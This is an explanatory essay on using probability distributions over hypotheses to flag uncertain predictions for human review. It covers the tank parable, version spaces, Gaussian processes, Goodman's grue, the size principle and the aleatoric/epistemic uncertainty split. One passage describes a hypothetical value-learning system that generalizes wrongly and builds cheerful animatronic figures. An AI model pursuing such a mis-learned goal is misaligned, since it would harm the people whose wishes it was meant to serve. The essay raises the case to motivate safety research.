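# Flagging uncertain predictions with a probability distribution over hypotheses

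## Why the same data can support different predictions

A machine-learning system is trained on inputs paired with the right answers. Training finds a rule that reproduces those answers, and the system then applies the rule to new inputs. Usually many rules reproduce the same answers, but they can give different answers for new inputs. Bayesian methods consider all of these rules and assign each a probability. If rules with substantial probability disagree about a new input, the examples don't determine its answer, and the system can pass the input to a person.

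The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, the US Army built a neural network (a program full of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match the examples) to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well after so little training that the researchers became suspicious and rechecked the photographs. Every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones.

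The tank story probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable and credit it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but that article has no Soviet tanks. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes the passage. In it, the army's network had to tell woods with half-hidden tanks from empty woods, the tanks were photographed on the sunny day, and the Dreyfuses themselves call the story a "legend". *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), another MIRI paper, cites the same article but says the tanks were photographed on the cloudy day. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, which contradict one another on the decade, the army, the camera and the feature that distinguished the photos. One of them, from a 2000 software tutorial, has Soviet tanks in the sun and American ones under cloud.

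According to that essay, the story most likely began with a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, who worked on computer vision in the early 1960s, wrote in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone checked. The talk may have concerned work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Their image processing seems to have removed differences in overall brightness. If so, their system could hardly have made the famous mistake.

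Other cases are better attested, though less dramatic. Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues that his laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs, each kind on its own day. The size of the bubbles in the slides varied with the day, and a classifier learned to use it to identify the bugs with remarkable accuracy. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on one collection to 36% on another. The essay presents this as reassuring because accuracy stayed well above zero, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to act on each answer.

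### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to keep some examples out of training and test the finished rule on them. This would not have helped with the tanks. In the Dreyfus version, the network passes the test because the held-out photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the general danger that a model can do well on the measure that guided its training and still act unsafely in a different setting.

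A *hypothesis* is a candidate function from inputs to answers, or to probabilities of answers. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses that the learner considers. Each hypothesis h starts with a *prior*, P(h), which is its probability before the learner has any data. The *likelihood*, P(D | h), is the probability that h gives to the data D that the learner then observes. For a hypothesis that outputs definite answers, the likelihood is 1 if all its answers match the examples and 0 if even one of them fails. The *posterior*, P(h | D), is the probability of h once the data are in, and Bayes' rule gives its value:

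P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ in the class and only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so each posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. Two hypotheses with equal likelihoods therefore have posteriors in the same ratio as their priors, however many examples the learner has seen.

### Four hypotheses about the tanks

Suppose a learner records two features of each photograph, the tank's type and the weather, and considers four hypotheses about when the answer should be "Soviet".

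| The answer is "Soviet" if… | Prior | Sunny Soviet tank | Cloudy US tank | Sunny US tank | Cloudy Soviet tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tank is of Soviet type | 0.3 | Soviet | US | US | Soviet |
| the sun is shining | 0.5 | Soviet | US | Soviet | US |
| both hold | 0.1 | Soviet | US | US | US |
| at least one holds | 0.1 | Soviet | US | Soviet | Soviet |

These numbers are invented for this example, but they are not absurd. Sunshine gets the largest prior because brightness is a simple property of a picture, and Taylor and colleagues expect a classifier to find very simple boundaries. The table lists every hypothesis about these two features that fits the training photographs. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of photograph, and there are 16 ways to assign "Soviet" or "US" to four kinds. The training photographs fix the answer for sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones,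 which eliminates 12 of the 16 and leaves the four in the table.

All four hypotheses fit the training data perfectly, so each has likelihood 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Even a million more photographs from the same two days would not change the posterior.

When the learner is in use and sees a Soviet tank in sunshine, all four hypotheses predict "Soviet". Their probabilities add up to 1, so the learner can answer without help. For an American tank in sunshine, the sunshine hypothesis and the "at least one" hypothesis predict "Soviet", with a combined probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while the other two predict "US", with the remaining 0.4. Because the hypotheses disagree, the learner flags the picture for a person to look at.

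If the person's label is "US", the sunshine and "at least one" hypotheses predicted the wrong label, so their likelihood drops to 0. Tank type and "both" remain with 0.3 and 0.1, and Bayes' rule divides each by their sum, 0.4, to give posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. These two hypotheses still disagree about cloudy photographs of Soviet tanks. When the learner sees one, it gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.75 and flags the photograph too. The label "Soviet" would leave only tank type, and "US" would leave only "both". Either way, the learner would not need to ask anything more about these two features.

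If the person had labelled the sunny American tank "Soviet", perhaps because the army had wanted a weather detector from the start, sunshine would have had a posterior of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, and "at least one" about 0.17. The original photographs don't rule this out. The Dreyfuses made much the same observation in 1992, when they wrote that one could equally say the network had been using a different definition all along and the difference had only now come to light. They concluded that a network must share the brain's architecture, and even its socialization, to generalize as people do. The Bayesian learner in the example needs only to have the intended rule among its hypotheses (a later section covers what happens when that rule is missing) and a person who can answer two questions.

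A learner that keeps only its best-fitting rule has to break a tie, since all four hypotheses fit equally well. If it prefers simple or probable rules, it will select sunshine and answer "Soviet" for the sunny American tank, and its output will look just like its output for a real Soviet tank. Breaking the tie in favor of tank type would give the right answer, but the output still wouldn't show that there had been a tie. The Bayesian learner is no better at guessing. If forced to choose, it would also answer "Soviet", because it gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Its only advantage is that it reports this probability, so someone can see that the prediction is uncertain. Taylor and colleagues remark that neural networks, by contrast, are notoriously overconfident, and that non-Bayesian methods do not by default identify such cases.

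### Version spaces, and why the weights matter

Part of this requires no probabilities. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. This set of rules is the *version space*. The method removes the rules that conflict with each new example, and it never has to backtrack. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. In the tank example, the version space has four members after training, two after the first question and one after the second.

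A version space shows that hypotheses disagree about the sunny American tank, but not how evenly they are split. This is a serious weakness when the hypothesis class is large. In the extreme case, the class contains every possible function from photographs to answers. For any function that fits the training data, reversing its answer on one unseen photograph produces another function that fits just as well. The fitting functions therefore come in pairs that disagree on that photograph, and exactly half of them answer "Soviet". This is true of every unseen photograph, however ordinary, so a learner that asked whenever its version space was split would ask about all of them.

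So something has to favor some hypotheses over others. In Mitchell's method, only the choice of hypothesis class does this. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* points out that candidate elimination adds no bias beyond that of the language used to state hypotheses, and warns that the version space can easily become empty. A prior allows finer control because it can include a strange rule, such as one that has memorized the training photographs and answers at random on all others, but give it so little probability that it hardly affects any prediction.

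However, the flags are now only as reliable as the prior. If the sunshine hypothesis had started with a probability of 0.97 and the other three with 0.01 each, the learner would have given the sunny American tank a 0.98 probability of being Soviet, and a person who reviewed only the doubtful cases might never have seen it.

### The problem as the 2016 agenda put it

Taylor and colleagues call the task *inductive ambiguity identification*. Induction is reasoning from examples to a general rule, and it is ambiguous when more than one rule fits the examples. A system should notice when the training data do not settle the answer to a new case, and should then ask, "querying the user only when necessary". The name came from an earlier agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* asked how to find the dimensions that a training set neglects, given that set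 and a model of the world. In the tank photographs, the neglected dimension is weather that varies independently of the tank. Taylor and colleagues regard "robustness to distributional change", a problem described by Amodei and co-authors in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), as the same technical challenge.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text version of a MIRI talk on the agenda, illustrates this with a classifier trained on eight points on a plane, four positive and four negative. Many different boundaries separate the two groups, and the speaker draws four of them. A new point falls on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, so the classifier flags it for labeling and then redraws its boundaries. The talk also gives the example of training pictures that contain only house cats and dogs. It may be impossible to infer from these pictures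 that a wild cat is a cat. People know that it is from other sources, which the classifier doesn't have.

MIRI was interested in systems that learn from examples what people want, where a wrong generalization could do far more harm than a misidentified tank. Soares imagines a training set with high ratings for happy people and low ratings for needless suffering. The intended rule fits these examples, but so does a rule that assigns high value to anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness, and a powerful system with that rule might start building cheerful animatronic figures. Adding an animatronic figure with a low rating would separate the two rules, as a sunny American tank does in the photographs, but it is easy to leave out because the point seems too obvious to need an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after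 a certain period. For some simple hypothesis classes, there are learning rules with proofs of roughly this kind, including limits on the number of queries.

Asking operators about ambiguities only when necessary is as hard as noticing the ambiguities. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking its operators about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy people need to have brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Each question concerns a real gap in the training data. A person would dismiss the first two immediately, and a Bayesian learner can do the same if its prior is right. If the hypotheses on which wind matters together hold a millionth of the posterior, a change in the wind alone cannot shift the probability of any answer by more than a millionth. Soares did not offer such a prior. He suggested studying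 how people learn concepts from so few examples, or looking for some other compact test of which ambiguities matter.

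## How a distribution over functions predicts unseen inputs

For the sunny American tank, the learner added the probabilities of the hypotheses that answered "Soviet" and got 0.6. The general form of this calculation is the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses and weights each one by its posterior:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D)

Here x is the new input, y is a possible answer, and the sum is over every hypothesis h in the class. In the tank example, p(y | x, h) was always 0 or 1, but a hypothesis may give probabilities in between.

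If the hypotheses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in three tosses. Each hypothesis is a value h between 0 and 1 for the coin's probability of heads, and the prior is uniform. Three heads have likelihood h³, so the posterior density is 4h³. The integral of h × 4h³ from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 4/5 that the next toss lands heads. A learner that kept only the best-fitting hypothesis, h = 1, would assign tails a probability of 0 after just three tosses.

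Averaging over hypotheses usually gives a wider prediction than using the most probable hypothesis alone. The variance of the averaged prediction is the sum of two parts: the average of the variances that the individual hypotheses predict, and the variance of their mean predictions around the overall mean. A learner that uses only one hypothesis leaves out the second part. Suppose one hypothesis has posterior probability 0.6 and predicts 10, another has posterior probability 0.4 and predicts 20, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The more probable hypothesis alone gives a prediction of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The average has a mean of 14 and a variance of 1 + 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The mean of 14 is a poor answer, since neither hypothesis predicts a value near it, but the large standard deviation is a reason to flag the input.

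Averaging over the hypotheses does not always widen the prediction. If the most probable hypothesis makes a much vaguer prediction than the others, the average can be narrower than that hypothesis's own prediction.

### Gaussian process regression

When the answer is a number that varies smoothly with the input, infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, so they can't be listed in a table. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, start with the simplest case, where every hypothesis is a straight line. The prior on the line's intercept and slope is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and so is the measurement noise, which makes the posterior Gaussian too. Averaging over all the lines gives the same central prediction as the most probable line, so the only benefit is the error bar, which widens for large inputs because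 uncertainty about the slope affects the prediction more there.

A *Gaussian process* allows far more flexible curves. It puts the prior directly on the function's values: the value at each input is a random variable, and the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two things specify the process completely. One is the mean function, which people usually set to zero. The other is the covariance function or *kernel*, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

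k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

With this kernel, the values at neighboring inputs are almost equal and the values at distant inputs are almost independent. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far you have to move before the function can change much. The kernel also builds in the assumptions that the functions are infinitely smooth and that they are equally wiggly everywhere, since the covariance depends only on the distance between two inputs.

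To get the posterior, one could draw functions from the prior and throw away all those that miss a measured point, much as the training photographs eliminated 12 of the 16 rules about tanks. This would take far too long, but for Gaussian distributions there is an exact shortcut. At a new input x, the posterior mean and variance of the function are:

mean(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

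K is the table of covariances between all pairs of training inputs, c(x) is the column of covariances between the new input and each training input, y is the column of measured values, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus a second term, which is the amount by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about the function at x. The variance for a new noisy measurement at x, rather than for the function itself, is larger by σ².

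A minimal example has a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and one noiseless measurement at x = 0. K is then the single number 1 and c(x) is exp(−x²/2), so the predictive variance is 1 − exp(−x²) and the predictive mean is the measured value times exp(−x²/2).

| New input x | Variance | Mean if the measured value was 1 | Mean if the measured value was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
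| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 4.41 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At x = 3 the measurement has almost no effect, and the learner is back to its prior.

The variance column is the same for both measured values because y does not appear in the formula for the variance. As Rasmussen and Williams note, with a given kernel the variance depends only on where the measurements are, and this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. A learner that flags inputs by their variance will therefore flag the same inputs whatever the measured value is. This is true even for a value of 5, which should suggest that something is wrong with the prior, since it is five standard deviations from the mean and a value at least that far away has a chance of less than one in a million under this prior.

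The measured values affect the predicted variance if the learner also fits the kernel to the data. The learner usually chooses the kernel settings with the highest *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the prior as a whole gives to the measurements. With a single measurement of 5, the best-fitting prior variance is 25, and the variance at x = 0.5 rises from 0.22 to about 5.5. If the measurement is 0.1 instead, the best-fitting prior variance is 0.01, and the variance at x = 0.5 drops to about 0.002. Fitting the kernel therefore needs a reasonable amount of data, because a single measurement that happened to be near zero would make the predicted variance almost zero everywhere.

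With enough data, the method can predict very well. Rasmussen and Williams report a test on a robot arm with seven joints, in which the learner predicts the torque at one joint from 21 positions, velocities and accelerations. Its error was 0.011, compared with 0.075 for linear regression, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. The computation needed for the exact method grows with the cube of the number of training cases. There were 44,484 cases, so the test had to use an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the method predicts for inputs far from the data.

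### What counts as doubtful away from the data

Suppose the learner with one measurement flags every input whose variance is above 0.5. With a length scale of 1, it flags every input more than 0.83 from the measurement. That distance grows to 2.5 with a length scale of 3 and shrinks to 0.25 with a length scale of 0.3. At x = 1, the variance is 0.11 with a length scale of 3 and almost exactly 1 with a length scale of 0.3.

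Choosing between these length scales takes more than one measurement, because each gives a single measured value the same probability. Rasmussen and Williams generated noisy data from a process with a length scale of 1 and fitted it with length scales of 1, 0.3 and 3. Two of the data points were close together but had different values. With a length scale of 1, the fit modeled the difference as noise. With 0.3, the fit had almost no noise and bent sharply between the two points, and its error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With 3, the fit was a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly highest for the correct length scale of 1.

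The prior determines how uncertainty behaves far from the data. With a prior over straight lines, the error bar grows without limit. With the squared-exponential kernel, it levels off at its prior value. The worst of the three is a prior over sums of a few bumps placed where the data are. Far from the bumps, every function in the class is close to zero, so the model predicts zero with almost no uncertainty. All three priors could fit the same measurements about equally well, yet they would flag very different cases for a person to review. These priors are much easier to inspect than a prior over the weights of a neural network.

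### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this dependence on prior assumptions also arises outside curves and kernels. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* presents it, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t and found all of them green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue both fit these observations perfectly, but the second predicts that the next emerald first examined after t will be blue.

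Both hypotheses have likelihood 1 until t, as the four tank hypotheses did, so only their priors distinguish them. A learner that started with equal priors would assign equal probability to green and blue for the first emerald after t, and would flag it, however many emeralds it had seen before. Every possible t also has its own grue-like hypothesis, so such a learner could have a reason to flag a prediction at any time.

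The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed rejecting predicates like "grue" on roughly the grounds that their definitions mention a particular time. But whether a predicate's definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that no feature of the words' form or meaning separates good predicates from bad ones. He argued instead that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this describes how people choose predicates but does not offer an ultimate justification for the choice.

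A ban on dates would also exclude some true hypotheses. If a government raises a tax from 20% to 22% on January 1, the correct rule for the tax has the same form as "grue".

Simplicity priors try to make the preference for "green" precise. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program and giving it a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If the program for "grue" needs 30 more bits than the program for "green", to store the date and the switch, then the prior favors "green" over "grue" by about a billion to one. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Goodman's problem also remains, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and "grue" has the shorter program in a language whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen".

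Solomonoff's defenders point out that any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator of fixed length, so changing the language can alter the weight of any hypothesis by at most a fixed factor. This is only a partial answer, because that factor can be arbitrarily large for a sufficiently strange language, so choosing the language is still a way of choosing the prior.

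### The size principle

So far, every hypothesis that fits the data has had the same likelihood. In the tank example, each hypothesis was only used to predict the labels of photographs that someone else had chosen. The likelihoods can differ if a teacher picks examples at random from the members of a concept and the learner can assume this. A hypothesis on which the concept has |h| members then gives each example a probability of 1/|h|, and gives n examples a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. By this *size principle*, smaller concepts have higher likelihoods among the hypotheses that fit, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

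Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested prediction from a distribution over hypotheses with a game about numbers up to 100. Eight people saw one or more random examples of a hidden concept and judged how probable it was that other numbers belonged to it. After the single example 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with numbers such as 8 and 17 slightly higher. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the powers of two belonged and that nothing else did. The even numbers also include all four examples, but there are 50 of them and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. Four random draws from the powers of two are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely to give these examples as four draws from the even numbers. After one example the factor is only about 8, and many hypotheses still affect the prediction.

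Tenenbaum's model averaged over 5,083 hypotheses, which were either intervals such as "16 to 23" or mathematical properties such as "even". Its predictions correlated closely with people's judgments (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A version that used only the smallest consistent hypothesis reached 0.47, because it generalized much too narrowly from one example, or from examples such as 16, 23, 19 and 20 that fit many similar intervals. A version that averaged but ignored the size of hypotheses reached 0.74, because its predictions did not sharpen with more examples. The judgments came from only eight people, and the model had two adjustable settings in its prior. But combining averaging with the size principle also worked better than using either alone in an experiment on learning words from photographs.

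Without a prior, the size principle would favor absurd concepts, such as Tenenbaum's example of "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". This set has four members instead of six, so the four examples are (6/4)⁴, or about five times, as likely under it as under "all powers of two". The set that contains only the examples always has the highest likelihood. *How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) gives a parallel case from language. A child who hears "horse" applied to three different horses could take it to mean all animals, all horses, or all horses except Clydesdales. The likelihood counts against "all animals", because three random animals would hardly all be horses, but only the prior counts against the exception for Clydesdales.

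Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, built a prior that works against the size principle. They arranged ten mammals in a tree of 19 clusters according to how similar people judged them to be, and let a hypothesis be one cluster or a combination of two or three. If each cluster has a probability φ of being part of the concept, each additional cluster multiplies the prior by φ/(1 − φ). Suppose a disease is known to affect two species. The hypothesis that it affects all ten mammals needs one cluster and has a likelihood of 1/100. The hypothesis that it affects only those two needs two clusters and has a likelihood of 1/4, which is 25 times higher. With φ = 0.1, the narrow hypothesis has a prior 9 times lower than the broad one and is still more probable after the two observations, but with φ = 0.01 its prior is 99 times lower and the broad hypothesis is more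 probable.

In Sanjana and Tenenbaum's own experiment, 24 people judged whether horses could catch a disease found in other animals. They thought it less likely after hearing of three infected chimps than after just one. The effect was small, but it appeared for all five kinds of animal tested. The size principle predicts it, because if horses could catch the disease too, it would be unlikely for all three cases to be chimps.

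This reasoning is only valid if the sampling really is random, and a learner that wrongly assumes so can become confident when it should be uncertain. For example, suppose a learner starts with the four tank hypotheses and their original priors, then sees ten photographs of Soviet tanks, all in sunshine. It treats them as random draws from everything that counts as "Soviet", and assumes that the four kinds of photograph are equally common. The hypothesis that a picture is "Soviet" only if both conditions hold covers one kind of photograph, tank type and sunshine cover two each, and "at least one" covers three. After ten photographs, the "both" hypothesis has a posterior of about 0.99. The learner then gives a Soviet tank under cloud a 0.3% probability of being Soviet, and does not ask about it. The tanks were all in sunshine because the photographer came on one day, and the flag was supposed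 to catch that accident.

### Can evidence replace the prior?

Every method of generalizing needs something like a prior because, as with version spaces, for any function that fits the data, another fits just as well but gives a different output on some unseen input. Tenenbaum and colleagues trace this point back to Plato and note that psychologists call the extra ingredient constraints, machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias and statisticians call it priors. A learner that keeps one best-fitting rule also has this ingredient, in its choice of hypothesis class and its way of breaking ties.

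Prior assumptions can greatly reduce the number of hypotheses to consider. Tenenbaum and colleagues count about 10⁴⁶ possible networks of cause and effect among 16 variables. If each variable is either a disease or a symptom, and causal links run only from diseases to symptoms, about 10²³ networks remain. Knowing which variables are diseases reduces the number to about 10¹⁸. They add that a smaller hypothesis class makes generalization more accurate only if it still contains the truth or something close to it.

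A uniform prior still makes an assumption, because it depends on how one describes the hypotheses. With a uniform prior on the coin's probability of heads, h, the chance of a fourth head was 4/5. With a uniform prior on h², the chance that two tosses both land heads, it is 5/6. A uniform prior over all possible functions is no better than an unweighted version space, since it gives each label a 50% probability for every unseen photograph.

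The standard reply is that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the two coin priors give probabilities of 301/302 and 302/303 for heads on the next toss, which differ by about 0.00001. The prior's influence shrinks because the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. If each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under a false one, 20 observations overturn prior odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis. People with very different priors can therefore come to agree, as long as none of them gave the truth a probability of zero.

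This reply is strong when the observations distinguish the hypotheses. It fails for "green" and "grue" before t, and for tank type and sunshine in the army's photographs, because each new observation is equally likely under both hypotheses (a likelihood ratio of 1). Similarly, repeating the noiseless measurement at x = 0 any number of times would leave the variance at x = 1 at 0.63.

Measurements in one place can reduce uncertainty in another, but only because of the prior. Suppose the learner with the squared-exponential kernel takes a second exact measurement extremely close to x = 0, so that it knows the function's slope there as well as its value. The variance at x = 1 drops from 0.63 to about 0.26. With enough exact measurements in a tiny interval around 0, the variance would approach zero at every input, because functions drawn from this prior are so smooth that their values on a small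 interval determine the rest. If the real function has a kink at 0.5, the learner's confidence beyond that point is unfounded.

When a person answers a flagged case, the learner gets evidence where it was missing. But the learner uses its current posterior to choose which cases to flag. Suppose the true function changes over distances of 0.3, but the learner assumes a length scale of 3 and flags variances above 0.5. Its variance at x = 1 is 0.11, so it answers without asking a person and never gets the label that could have shown the length scale to be wrong.

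## Telling ignorance of the rule from noise in the outcome

The posterior predictive distribution can give an answer a probability of 0.5 either because the outcome is random or because the learner doesn't know which rule produces it. Suppose a learner has to predict whether a coin will land heads. If the learner knows that the coin is fair, every hypothesis left in its posterior gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does the average. Now suppose the coin came from a box with two trick coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, and the learner can't tell which it is. Half of the posterior gives heads a probability of 0.99, the other half gives it 0.01, and the average is 0.5 again.

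*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. With the fair coin all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and with the trick coin nearly all of it is epistemic. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the distinction to the difference between several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis and several who contradict one another.

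One toss would nearly settle which trick coin it is, but a thousand tosses of the fair coin would not help to predict the next one. If a learner reports only the average of 0.5, readers can't see this difference.

### Splitting the entropy

The most common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty starts from *entropy*. For a choice between two answers, it is 0 if one of them is certain and 1 bit if they are equally likely:

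H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Write w(h) for the posterior probability of hypothesis h, and p̄(y) for the posterior predictive probability of answer y. Since p̄(y) is the weighted average of p(y | h), its entropy is:

H(p̄) = −Σ w(h) Σ p(y | h) log₂ p̄(y)

The outer sum is over hypotheses and the inner sum is over answers. The logarithm of p̄(y) equals log₂ p(y | h) minus log₂ [p(y | h) / p̄(y)], and substituting this gives two terms:

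H(p̄) = Σ w(h) H(p(y | h)) + Σ w(h) Σ p(y | h) log₂ [p(y | h) / p̄(y)]

The left term is the *expected entropy*, the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions. It serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty because, according to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), fixing a hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, and the learner has to average because it doesn't know which one to fix. The right term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the hypothesis. It measures how far the hypotheses' predictions lie from their average, and it is zero only if they all agree.

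| Posterior over the probability of heads | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.5 (fair coin) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half on 0.99, half on 0.01 (trick coin) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half on 1, half on 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Each trick coin on its own has an entropy of 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much the learner should expect to learn about the hypothesis from the answer. If the trick coin lands heads, the probability that it is the heads-prone coin rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and the entropy over the two hypotheses falls from 1 bit to 0.08. Researchers therefore also use mutual information to choose which questions to ask.

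Each of the four tank hypotheses gave a definite answer, so their expected entropy was zero. The learner gave the sunny American tank a 0.6 probability of being Soviet. The entropy of that prediction was 0.97 bits, all of it mutual information.

### Numerical answers, and the choice of measure

For numerical answers, the predictive variance splits in the same way. The aleatoric part is the average of the hypotheses' own variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their mean predictions. The earlier example with predictions of 10 and 20 had an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 24. In Gaussian process regression, the aleatoric part is the noise variance σ², and the epistemic part is the variance of the function at the new input.

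The variance split also works for yes-or-no answers if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The trick coin then has a total variance of 0.25, of which about 0.01 is aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) connects the variance split to mutual information, which it shows is approximately half the sum, over all possible answers, of the variance of each answer's probability divided by its mean. (This gives natural-log units, which convert to bits when divided by 0.693.) If two equally probable hypotheses predict 0.45 and 0.55, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.0072 bits. For the trick coin, the approximation gives only 0.69 bits instead of 0.92, because it assumes that the hypotheses' predictions are close together. The paper provides a warning score for such failures, but the score depends on how lopsided the predictions are, so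 it is zero for the trick coin's symmetric predictions.

Entropy and variance measure uncertainty under different losses, so they are not competing estimates of a single true quantity. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the smallest loss the learner can expect, judged by its own beliefs. If the learner guesses a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the learner states probabilities and loses −log p(y) when the answer is y, its best policy is to report its beliefs, and the expected loss is the entropy.

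Other losses give other measures of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the learner must say "yes" or "no" and loses 1 for each mistake, and two equally probable hypotheses give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The learner answers "yes" and expects to be wrong a quarter of the time. If it knew the right hypothesis, it would still answer "yes" and be wrong a quarter of the time on average. With this loss the epistemic uncertainty is zero because both hypotheses lead to the same answer, although the mutual information is 0.09 bits because they give that answer different probabilities.

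### The same predictions from different hypotheses

The split depends on how the learner describes its hypotheses, and different descriptions can give identical predictions. For example, the single hypothesis "the coin is fair" gives each of the eight sequences of three tosses a probability of 1/8. Eight hypotheses that each predict one sequence with certainty, and each have a posterior of 1/8, give the same predictions. But four of the eight predict heads on the next toss and four predict tails, so the mutual information is 1 bit instead of 0, and all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Any noisy hypothesis can become a mixture of deterministic ones in this way.

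We can also do the reverse and merge the two trick coins into a single hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and, if that toss lands heads, 0.98 on the second. With only one hypothesis, there can be no disagreement between hypotheses, so the mutual information is zero and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The mutual information and the aleatoric uncertainty therefore depend on how we divide the predictions into hypotheses as well as on the predictions themselves.

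A good partial reply is to measure how much information one answer gives about another. The first toss of the trick coin carries 0.86 bits of information about the second, while the first toss of the fair coin carries none. These values are the same under every description because they depend only on the joint distribution over the answers. Taylor and colleagues had already pointed out that a learner could represent ambiguity in a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries, without any disagreement between hypotheses. They thought useful guarantees might be possible if the distribution contained "a grain of truth", meaning it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others. They also expected reasoning with the full joint distribution to be intractable. Even 20 yes-or-no queries have more than a million combinations of answers.

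For repeated tosses, one can recover the hypotheses from the joint distribution if every hypothesis has to be a coin with a fixed bias, meaning that the tosses are independent and each has the same probability of heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of the tosses in an endless series doesn't affect their joint probability, then the joint distribution is a mixture of such coins, and there is only one such mixture. The fixed-bias requirement excludes six of the eight deterministic sequences, because they contain both heads and tails, and the merged trick coin, because its tosses are not independent.

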